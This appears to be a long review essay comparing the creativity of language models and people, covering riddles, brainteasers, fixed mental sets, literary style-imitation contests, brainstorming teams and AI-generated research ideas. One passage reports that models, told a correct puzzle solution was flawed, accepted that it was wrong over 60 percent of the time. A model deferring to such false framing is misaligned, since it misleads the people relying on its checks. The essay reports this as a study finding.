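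Each person answered 20 riddles in an online survey, and the scores clustered at 0 and 20, a split that the human average does not show. Mizumoto and colleagues connect this with the all-or-nothing character of insight. Practice may also explain some of the split, because Japanese people know such riddles from childhood, and those who have learned to listen for the pun have a large advantage. Prior exposure can therefore affect human scores as well as those of models.

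The riddles came from a public website, so the models may have seen them in training, though Mizumoto and colleagues argue that widespread memorization would have produced much higher scores. That argument is convincing for the models that scored in single figures, but less so for GPT-5. The researchers now keep 159 of the riddles private and plan to add new ones from children's books that are not online.

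### Finding the answer and not choosing it

Some of the models show their reasoning, and Mizumoto and colleagues found that it sometimes contained the right answer when the final answer was wrong. They call this verification failure. With the bread riddle, a model would fail this way if it considered moldy bread, a frying pan and a picture of bread, kept searching, and finally answered "moldy bread". They counted such cases in the four models whose reasoning they could use.

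| Model | Riddles answered | Correct | Wrong, with the right answer in the working | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 201 | 29 | 9 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 201 | 61 | 35 | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 199 | 42 | 48 | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 194 | 72 | 48 | 39% |

Grok 4 solved 37 percent of the 194 riddles. It would have solved 120, or 62 percent, if it had chosen the right answer every time that answer was among the candidates it wrote down. Boden expected in 2009 that machines would have more trouble rejecting dull combinations than making new ones, and these results are an example.

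The size of the effect is uncertain. A program counted a case whenever an accepted answer appeared word for word in the working before the final line. Mizumoto and colleagues regard the count as a minimum, since it misses correct answers that are worded differently. But the count could also overstate how often a model ignored an insight. DeepSeek R1 wrote about 52 lines of working per riddle, so the right word may sometimes have appeared by luck, without the model working out why it fit.

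A second objection is that the reasoning a model prints may not show how it reached its answer. Mizumoto and colleagues reply that even if the model wrote the reasoning afterwards to justify its choice, it still considered the right answer and rejected it. Their reply seems right, and it makes the finding fairly robust to this objection, though not to the problem of lucky guesses.

### Insight against brute force

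A solver can also reach a right answer without changing viewpoint, by trying every possibility. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, using 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers from the puzzle website Braingle. They defined a brute-force solution as an exhaustive search, and a creative one as reframing the problem or finding a shortcut, usually with little computation.

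One of their cases asks for a six-digit number, 416723, from a list of clues. The longest clue says to add up the number and five rearrangements of it, and that the first and last digits of the total are the number's last two digits in some order. The rearrangements sound arbitrary, but they are just the number rotated by one, two, three, four and five places. Each digit therefore lands once in every column, and every column adds up to the sum of the digits, 4 + 1 + 6 + 7 + 2 + 3 = 23. The total has to be

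23 × 111,111 = 2,555,553

Another clue says that the sum of the digits equals the number formed by the last two digits. Together, the two clues reduce to the short condition that the last two digits add up to less than ten. The human solution starts there, which leaves few numbers to try. OpenAI's o3 kept the long clue until the end, used it to test the remaining candidates, and listed all six numbers in its answer without noticing the pattern. Han and colleagues suspect that the model ranked the clues by length and left the longest for last.

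All the models found insightful solutions to a sizable share of the puzzles, but all of them sometimes used brute force where the human solution did not. Larger and more capable models used brute force less often, as did models given a hint or told to reason rigorously. o3 solved 79.6 percent of the mathematical puzzles and 68.4 percent of the logical ones, but only 66 and 50 percent of the 50 hardest in each set. Brute force was also more common on puzzles where the model could not summarize the human solution correctly, which suggests that models often use it because they cannot find the insight.

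The model o3 judged whether each solution used brute force, including its own, so the comparison between models is less reliable than the worked case. It is also debatable how much brute force counts against a machine, since the answer is just as correct and a fast program has less need of a shortcut than a person does. But brute force fails when there are too many possibilities to try, which Han and colleagues give as their reason for caring about insight.

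In the same study, Han and colleagues also tested how well models verify solutions. For 14 puzzles that o3 had got wrong, they presented the correct human solution as the flawed one and asked models to correct it using o3's solution. The models accepted that the correct solution was wrong more than 60 percent of the time.

### Staying with a method that no longer fits

Psychologists call the human version of some of these errors a mental set, or the Einstellung effect. People keep using a method that worked before, even when it no longer fits or a better one is available. In Abraham Luchins's classic experiments, people measured out water with three jugs. To get 100 units with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could fill the largest jug, then pour off enough to fill the first jug once and the third twice. After several problems like this, many people used the same method to get 20 units with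 jugs of 23, 49 and 3, although they could have filled the first jug and poured off enough to fill the third.

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tried a similar design on three models from 2024. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel and the answer is 5 + 9, while 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? has no such shortcut. Practice on problems without the shortcut did not hurt the models. GPT-4o solved about two of six shortcut problems without this practice and four of six with it. Haq and colleagues still concluded that the models show mental sets, citing the extra steps the models took when told to reason step by step. The prompt asked for those steps, and six problems per condition are too few to show much either way.

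Better evidence comes from tests of habits acquired in training. *MedEinst* (2026) uses altered medical cases in which small details point away from the familiar diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most accurate models on the unaltered cases, but its "bias trap rate" was 60.9 percent, well above that of some less capable models. Model size showed no meaningful relation to robustness. Search agents show something similar within a single task. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy after a record of fruitless searches than after a record of neutral documents. For seven of the eight, the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points.

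Yet models can drop a rule quickly when they get feedback that it no longer works. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people match cards by color, shape or number, hear only "correct" or "incorrect", and have to notice when the rule changes. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model except DeepSeek scored significantly higher than people on this test. Models probably do better here than on riddles because they get feedback after each card, whereas a riddle gives them none. The test is also decades old, so its logic may well be in the training data.

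### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles, and what newer models do

In most of these results, models do well when a puzzle resembles something in their training data and the old solution still works. They do badly when the resemblance is misleading or when the training data contains little like the puzzle.

Puzzles from the linguistics olympiads for school students show the second kind of failure. Majmudar and Filatova (2025) found in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* that o1 beat the average contestant on most topics. It did best with well-documented languages such as Italian and Turkish, where it may have been translating instead of solving. On a puzzle about Afrihili, an invented language with few written texts, contestants averaged 89 percent and o1 scored 48 percent. On the hardest puzzles about writing systems, contestants averaged 45.2 percent and o1 scored 24.5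 percent, although the models had to read those puzzles as images, which may have lowered their scores.

Newer reasoning models have changed this second half of the pattern. Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 test puzzles in Dutch for *The Shared Word*, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. In their example, the clues describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. *Rose* fits the coach and the drink, *Boer* fits the coach and the profession, and *Kardinaal* fits the drink and the profession. Only *advocaat* fits all three, since it is a coach's surname, a drink like eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer.

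GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 59.2 percent of the puzzles, about as many as the better of the two people who attempted the whole set (61.0 and 49.5 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 88.8 percent. The best open-weight model solved only 39.3 percent. The puzzles are new, but their clues derive from Dutch Wikipedia, which the models have probably read. A simple search program with access to the Wikipedia descriptions and 2,087 candidate words found 69 percent of the answers, so much of the task depends on broad knowledge and matching, where a model has an advantage over nine Dutch volunteers.

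*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses riddles, ciphers, wordplay and other puzzles from a website where hobbyists set them for one another. On a shared set of 255 text puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 66.1 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 28.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so well in Dutch, solved 60 percent. To check for contamination, Sharma and colleagues used 56 puzzles from May 2026 or later, after the training cutoff of six of the nine models. They call this check useful but not decisive, because the sample is small and the newer puzzles may differ in difficulty.

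These tests show that the newest reasoning models are much better at solving puzzles they have not seen. Neither test contains a decoy like the altered cowboy riddle, so they do not show whether the same models would still invent a trick where there is none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests that this fault can also be fixed.

Even the best models needed help with the harder puzzles. Setters had supplied hints for 40 of the 255 puzzles, and without them accuracy on those 40 fell from 55.3 to 44.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 50 to 35 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Seventeen puzzles were solved by none of the nine models. The site's users have almost certainly solved most of those, because setters had to supply the answer to only about 1 percent of the puzzles in the whole collection. This is a much higher human standard than the average volunteer, since only one of the site's thousands of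 users has to solve a puzzle.

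## Stories and practical ideas judged by readers and experts

Stories and practical ideas, such as plans for saving water, have no single correct answer, so people have to judge them. The results depend partly on who the judges are. In one large experiment on short fiction, trained writers and general readers had opposite preferences.

### How panels judge creative work

Researchers usually measure the creativity of stories and ideas with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts independently score the same works by their own sense of what is creative, without a definition or checklist. If their scores agree well, researchers treat the average as a measure of creativity. When some of the works come from machines, researchers also hide the source of each one, because readers judge a text differently when they know a machine wrote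 it.

Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, prefer this technique to divergent-thinking tests, which they say have little validity. One drawback is that judges score the works relative to one another, so a 7 in one study does not mean the same as a 7 in another, and a model's score depends on the human work it is judged against.

Researchers disagree about how expert the judges need to be. Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed the evidence in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and concluded that novices may be poor judges, but that quasi-experts, who have some relevant training, could be a reasonable compromise. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most of the evidence favors experts and quasi-experts.

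Untrained readers can be poor judges of poetry. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025) ranked 90 poems by where they were published, as a proxy for quality. The best non-expert ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with that order, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87, though its training data may have included some of the published poems.

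### Imitating fifty authors

Early comparisons of fiction favored human writers. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), ten experts applied creativity tests to 48 stories, some from the *New Yorker* and some by models. Later researchers cite the results as evidence that prompting alone does not produce literary fiction. *Fabula* (2026) lists writers' complaints about model-written text: repetition, clichés, little subtext, and predictable, moralizing endings.

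Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a more demanding contest in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American programs for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the country's highest degree for creative writers. Several have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers.

The writers and the models had the same task of writing up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate, so neither the writers nor the models had to decide what happens. In the summary for Ottessa Moshfegh, a narrator keeps replaying footage of the September 11 attacks and admires a woman who leaps from the North Tower.

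Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 50 each from the same prompt. Readers saw a human excerpt and a model's excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

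For the second half of the experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They split each book into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained the model to write the author's original passage from its description. The training set excluded the passages that the human writers had recreated.

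The table shows how often readers chose the model's excerpt over the human one.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer in style | 51% | 80% |

The paper gives the last column directly. The prompted column follows from its odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the model's excerpt with probability p, the odds for it are p/(1 − p), and the odds for the human excerpt are the inverse. Dividing the first by the second gives

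odds ratio = (p/(1 − p))²

When trained writers compared the quality of human excerpts and prompted AI text, the odds ratio was 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. The square root of 0.13 gives the odds of choosing the AI excerpt, 0.36, which is a probability of 0.36/1.36, or about 0.265. The trained writers therefore chose the human excerpt nearly three times out of four, a clear preference but smaller than "eightfold" suggests.

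Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same contest with a smaller group of 131 lay judges. The study appears to use the same writers, authors and pairs of excerpts as the earlier paper, so it is not an independent replication. Three experts and five lay judges voted on each pair, and the majority in each group decided that group's preference. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of pairs when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the model's text in 62.2 percent after fine-tuning. Lay judges preferred the human text in only 44 percent of pairs when the models worked from a prompt, and the model's text in 68.9 percent after fine-tuning. The experts' 82.7 percent is higher than the figure in the earlier paper partly because a majority vote counts a two-to-one split as a full win.

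### Why experts and general readers disagreed

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also asked the judges to explain their choices. Lay judges mostly praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One of them asked about an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They considered the narrator's point of view, whether an image served the theme, and whether the tone seemed earned.

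An expert and a lay judge disagreed about the voice of one excerpt. The expert praised it as odd and internet-soaked, and said it brought out the character's humor and self-contempt. The lay judge found the excerpt hard to grasp, had to reread it, and preferred the other one in the pair, which used simple language.

The experts also agreed with one another much more than lay judges did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was between 0.41 and 0.67 among experts and between 0.07 and 0.22 among lay judges. Lay judges' preferences are still evidence of what the public likes to read, but they are weaker evidence of which text is more original, because a style that is easy to read is often familiar.

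Smooth prose also appealed to the experts. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told them which excerpts were machine-written, one writer admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over something newer. Another was "pretty horrified" not to have noticed the difference.

### What the reversal means for a fixed limit

The reversal is strong evidence against a fixed ceiling on how well a language model can write short literary prose. The fine-tuned GPT-4o was still a next-token predictor, built from one of the three models that had lost. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

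Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that an automatic detector identified 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained writers were less likely to choose excerpts that the detector rated as more machine-like. The density of clichés accounted for only 16.4 percent of that effect, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning.

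*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) hypothesizes that ready-made assistants write this way because their training rewards answering questions and clearing up uncertainty, while a novelist often has to withhold an answer. In its tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did well on consistency and clarity but poorly at explaining things only when the story needed it. The scores came from language models and fixed rules instead of readers, but they suggest that the tendency has persisted since the models of 2024.

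The fine-tuning result also has limits. The first test pooled three models and 50 authors, while the second used one model and 30 authors, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the difference between them. Comparing results author by author partly avoids this problem, and fine-tuning raised the model's win rate on quality for 24 of the 30 authors. The 90 pairs in the second test also contain only 30 different machine excerpts, each paired with three human ones, so a few lucky excerpts could have had a large effect.

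The model also had far more of each author's writing to learn from. Its training text was on average 583 times as long as the prompt, although the writers chose whom to imitate and presumably already knew some of the books.

A more basic limit is that the contest tested imitation. In Boden's terms, writing a new passage in Marilynne Robinson's style is exploratory creativity, because Robinson had already invented the style. The excerpts were also too short to test plot or character development. The experiment shows that a model can write a convincing page in a known voice, which is more than most people can do, but neither the models nor the human writers had to create a new voice.

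Other readers have shown a similar preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54 percent preferred the machine's. The report of this result doesn't mention any fine-tuning on a particular author. People chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical readers.

### Rare phrases and creative phrases

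In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely and rate individual expressions, because a preference between two whole excerpts does not show which phrases the reader found creative. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fit its context, and seemed original to the reader. The first two criteria break down the "value" half of the standard definition of creativity.

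Saakyan and colleagues wanted to check a popular shortcut called n-gram novelty. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the shortcut counts a text as more creative if its word sequences seldom or never appear in a huge collection of writing. They measured rarity with perplexity:

perplexity = (P(w₁) × P(w₂) × … × P(w_N))^(−1/N)

Each P is the chance of a word given the words before it, estimated from counts in the training text. A four-word phrase has a perplexity of 10 if each word follows the previous ones one time in ten, and 1,000 if each follows one time in a thousand.

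The human passages were 50 extracts of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction. Two models whose training text is public, OLMo and the larger OLMo-2, each wrote 25 passages from summaries of those extracts. The writers produced 8,618 ratings, including a small later addition.

Writers were more likely to call rarer phrases creative, with the odds about doubling for each standard deviation of rarity. But they found only about 9 percent of the rarest quarter of expressions creative, and a quarter of the creative expressions were more common than average. One writer rated "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative because of what it revealed about a couple, although it uses very ordinary words in an ordinary order. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" is rare, but a writer judged that it did not fit its passage.

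The models also had more trouble than human writers using rare phrases well. In the human passages, rarer phrases fitted their context as often as common ones. In the models' passages, each standard deviation increase in rarity cut the odds that a phrase fitted by about 38 percent for OLMo-2 and about 16 percent for OLMo. Simply pushing a model toward unusual wording is therefore likely to produce more phrases that don't fit.

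The later addition compared GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 with the human writers. The odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for each of these models as for people, and the two OLMo models had similar ratios. The estimates for the newer models are uncertain because each wrote only five passages. Plausible ratios ran from about 0.28 to 0.94, so the true gap could be very large or very small. The human passages were also from fiction that the *New Yorker* had chosen to publish. A ratio for expressions does not measure which complete passage a reader would prefer.

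Saakyan and colleagues then had models do the close reading. GPT-5 scored 41 out of 100 at finding the expressions that writers thought original, against about 10 for random guessing. It scored 13.5 at finding the expressions that did not fit, against about 2 for guessing. No reader could score 100, because writers often disagree. Still, the models were much worse at noticing misplaced phrases than original ones, which may be one reason they leave misplaced phrases in their own text.

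### Teams of models against teams of people

The results for practical ideas are quite different. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, gave six problems to 114 teams of three or six people and to teams of three or six AI agents. Two problems were social (plastic waste and unequal education) and two came from business (supply chains and staff who quit). The other two were invented so that the models could not have memorized solutions. One was about a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

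The agents ran on GPT-4.1, on the reasoning model o3, or on a mixture of models. They discussed the problem in several formats, and each team submitted an idea. GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea, human or machine, in about 100 words of plain language to hide its source. Five trained judges then scored the ideas for novelty and usefulness, with the human and machine ideas mixed together. Hu and colleagues put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and, as Simonton recommends, multiplied novelty by usefulness.

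| Measure | Human teams | Model teams |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.309 | 0.532 |
| Usefulness | 0.569 | 0.583 |
| Creativity (the product) | 0.151 | 0.297 |
| Creativity score that the top 5% of ideas exceeded | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The model teams won on all six problems, almost entirely because their ideas were more novel. The difference in usefulness was too small to be statistically significant. The last row matters because people usually want one very good idea, and here the best people lost the lead over the models that they had kept on the standard tests. Hu and colleagues also report that the best machine idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but that comparison is less fair because there were 4,541 machine ideas and only 341 human ones, and a larger set is likely to have a higher top score.

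Most of the advantage that the paper's title attributes to teamwork was present without it. A single GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.253, about 65 percent of the way from the human teams' average to the best GPT-4.1 team format, at 0.308. Some team formats did worse than the single agent. For example, GPT-4.1 teams that chose among their first ideas without discussing them scored 0.212. Discussion made little difference to o3 at its high reasoning setting, which scored between 0.322 and 0.345 in every format, possibly because a reasoning model already compares alternatives before it answers.

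In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar results with an older model, GPT-4. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. In one arrangement, one agent proposed an idea, such as a way to improve a staff cafeteria, and a second agent criticized it and scored it out of ten. The first agent then revised the idea until the second gave it a ten, which took about four rounds. Trained judges rated the resulting ideas as more creative than those of 102 human pairs on all three problems. A single agent that answered once beat the human pairs on two problems and tied on the third, which was about how society could save water.

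The results were again less clear for usefulness than for novelty. On the cafeteria problem, ideas from two agents with identical roles were no more useful than those from the human pairs. On a problem about disruptive staff parties, only the single agent's ideas were more useful than the human pairs' ideas. Luan and colleagues add that their problems had little emotional content and that the models might do less well at storytelling, which fits the experts' verdict on prompted fiction.

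### People working with a model

Most people use a model as a partner. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with GPT-4o. The partners took turns on the Alternative Uses Task and in writing short stories.

In the university's interview with two of the researchers (McAuliffe 2026, *Q&A*), the psychologist Roger Beaty says that two people together listed roughly ten uses for each object, while a person and the AI listed roughly twelve. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, while people's were about three. The pairs with an AI looked more original at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. That adjustment is reasonable if the extra words are padding, but it could also remove some deserved credit when a detail makes an idea original.

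The other main result, which length does not explain, is that people who worked together had more varied ideas than people who worked with the AI. This gap widened as the sessions went on, and it remained even when the researchers counted only the people's own contributions. According to *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, the preprint on the experiment, working with the AI made people's own creative responses worse than working with another person did. Clin Lai, who worked on the study with Beaty, suggests that people may have been less engaged when their partner was a machine. Dolan (2025), in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, describes another experiment in which pairs of people had more original ideas than individuals who used AI or a web search.

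This is compatible with the success of the model teams, because judges in the team studies scored each idea separately, while the Penn State researchers also measured how much the ideas differed across the whole group. Seventy-two people who brainstorm with the same model may each get a good idea, but those ideas may be similar. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had already found both effects in one experiment, where story ideas from a model improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories less varied as a group.

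### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain part of the pattern. Hu and colleagues stripped the style from every idea before the judges saw it, so awkward sentences and clichés could not count against a model. Knowing many fields could also help a model a lot, because an idea for reducing plastic waste might borrow from banking or biology. In the fiction experiments, the content was fixed, so the judges could compare only the wording.

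A model's set-up matters about as much as the task. Fine-tuning moved GPT-4o from losing to winning among trained writers, and changing the discussion format raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.212 to 0.308 on the same problems. A model's score with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what it could do with a different set-up.

Hu and colleagues' judges practised on 80 ideas per problem and agreed well with one another, but they did not have to be experts on supply chains or schools. Nobody tried the ideas out, so the usefulness scores are the judges' opinions about whether an idea would work. The trained writers who judged prose were closer to the expert panel that the Consensual Assessment Technique calls for.

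The human participants also worked under very different conditions. The MFA writers received $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Hu and colleagues recruited their teams mainly through university mailing lists, paid each person £15 for about an hour, and allowed up to 12 minutes per problem. Luan and colleagues' pairs had about 40 minutes per session and communicated by text chat. Neither team study selected people for experience with the problems, so the models beat educated volunteers working under time limits, and the results don't show how they would compare with people who solve such problems for a living.

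## Research ideas and projects compared with scientists' own

The model teams that proposed better ways to cut plastic waste competed with volunteers, and nobody tried their ideas out. Studies of scientific research instead compare models with professional researchers, and in some of these studies the researchers carried out the ideas.

A research project involves choosing a question, proposing an answer, designing a test of it and interpreting the result. A model can be good at one of these stages and poor at another, and much of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they test different stages.

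### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each write a research proposal for a new way of prompting language models. Each proposal addressed one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or social bias. The researchers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average.

The scientists' proposals were compared with those of a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts correctly distinguished human from machine proposals only half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing their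 source.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a difference that held up under three statistical tests. The researchers' ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, 6.61 to 6.34, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only the novelty finding is well supported, although the study is often summed up as showing that the model's ideas are "more novel but less feasible".

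Several features of the comparison favored the model. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers came up with their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas, so the model's selected best ideas were compared with the experts' ordinary ones. Reviewers also agreed on which ideas were good only 56.1 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent, and a reviewer can easily miss an idea copied from an obscure paper. Only about 200 of the model's 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, so asking for more mostly produced repeats.

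Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. Each researcher received one idea at random from a preferred topic, without knowing its source, and had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They spent 103 hours on average. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects.

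| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. It is less certain that the human projects ended up better. They scored significantly higher on everything in the table except novelty when each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but none of the differences is significant when each project is counted once. The second method is safer because several reviews of one project are not independent evidence. The evidence is therefore firm that the model's lead disappeared, but the human lead that replaced it may be due to chance.

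The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely beat a simple prompt. The model also proposed work that was too expensive to do. One of its ideas impressed reviewers because native speakers of several languages would judge the results, but the researcher carrying it out had to use a model as the judge instead, and a reviewer criticized this. Six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones had such a change, but the result stays the same without those six.

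A difference in effort may also have played a part, since researchers spent 94 hours on the model's ideas and 113 on the human ones. Si and colleagues attribute the gap in hours to the small sample. Both studies cover only prompting methods and a single model from mid-2024.

### Choosing a question

Si and colleagues set the topics, and most later experiments also give the model its question, so the evidence is thinnest for the earliest stage of research, choosing a question. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built a system that chooses its own. In 13 trial runs, rewording the brief description of the research area tended to change the subject of the questions a lot, so a person probably still had a strong influence on the choice. All five final runs led to a finished paper. AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the standard of a workshop, a smaller and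 less selective meeting than a main conference.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents still more freedom. They set a scope, which could be as wide as a whole field, and told the agents to make useful progress and not stop. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They describe much of the output as incremental advances of the kind that make up most of a working scientist's results. This is good evidence that agents can find questions they are able to answer, but weaker evidence about whether those questions were the ones most worth asking.

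Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* quotes a participant who found the papers technically correct but "neither interesting nor important." Yet ChatGPT came up with the idea for one of the conference's three top papers. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, had described the kinds of problems her company deals with and asked for proposals, so a person had still directed the model toward problems that mattered to the business.

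### Having an idea

Given a question, models now produce ideas that experts respect, but the ideas resemble one another. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students. Participants predicted which features of an academic paper, such as the share of women among its authors or whether it appeared in a social science journal, are associated with a discussion of racial or gender inequality in its title or abstract. They also wrote a theory explaining their predictions and drew it as a diagram of causes.

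Li and colleagues scored the predictions against patterns that a machine-learning program had found in a large collection of papers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The table shows the average individual score and the score for each group's combined predictions.

| Prediction | Average person | Average model | All people combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
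| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

On pairs of features for gender, both groups were close to guessing. The average model matched or beat the average scientist, but combining predictions generally helped the scientists more, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. On single features for race, the scientists as a group were significantly more accurate than the models as a group. The scientists' written theories also varied more. Between 92 and 100 percent of the models' theories fell into one dense cluster of similar texts, while most of the scientists' theories were unlike any others.

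Two senior academics rated a sample of the theories without knowing their source and preferred the models'. A model judge's ratings of all the theories also favored the models'. The models' theories were longer, with about seven causal links and five hidden variables, compared with about five and two in the scientists'. The extra links raised the ratings but had no reliable relation to the accuracy of the predictions, so Li and colleagues call the complexity partly "ornamental". The prompting ideas of 2024 also impressed reviewers more before anyone had tested them.

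A much larger experiment measured how many new concepts agents produce when they run whole projects. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, reports the experiment, and Maier (2026) describes its results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and shared a preprint server. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People chose the research topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

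The organizers compared 125 agent studies on continual learning, or teaching a model new things without it losing what it already knows, with 166 human papers on the same subject. They found that 90 percent of the human papers contributed something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a newly observed phenomenon, compared with 20 percent of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method was proposed in 76 percent of the human papers and 11 percent of the agent studies. Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

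That comparison exaggerates the gap. The human papers had all been accepted by leading conferences, which prefer new methods, while the agents' studies had passed no such filter. The agents' community also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, so agents lost less by reporting a problem without solving it. A fairer comparison used 202 agent studies and 202 ordinary human preprints from the same months. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about 2 points higher for rigor and for keeping claims in line with the evidence, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Two Gemini models gave these scores, and the agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. The true shortfall in new ideas is probably between the 0.39-point gap in novelty and the gap between 20 and 90 percent.

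### Designing the test

When the problem is fixed and has a clear score, the best models now choose experiments more efficiently than specialists do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, wrote eight new AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and tested 20 models and 24 experts on them. The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The models and experts only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor.

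The main measure compares how much processor time each side needs to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

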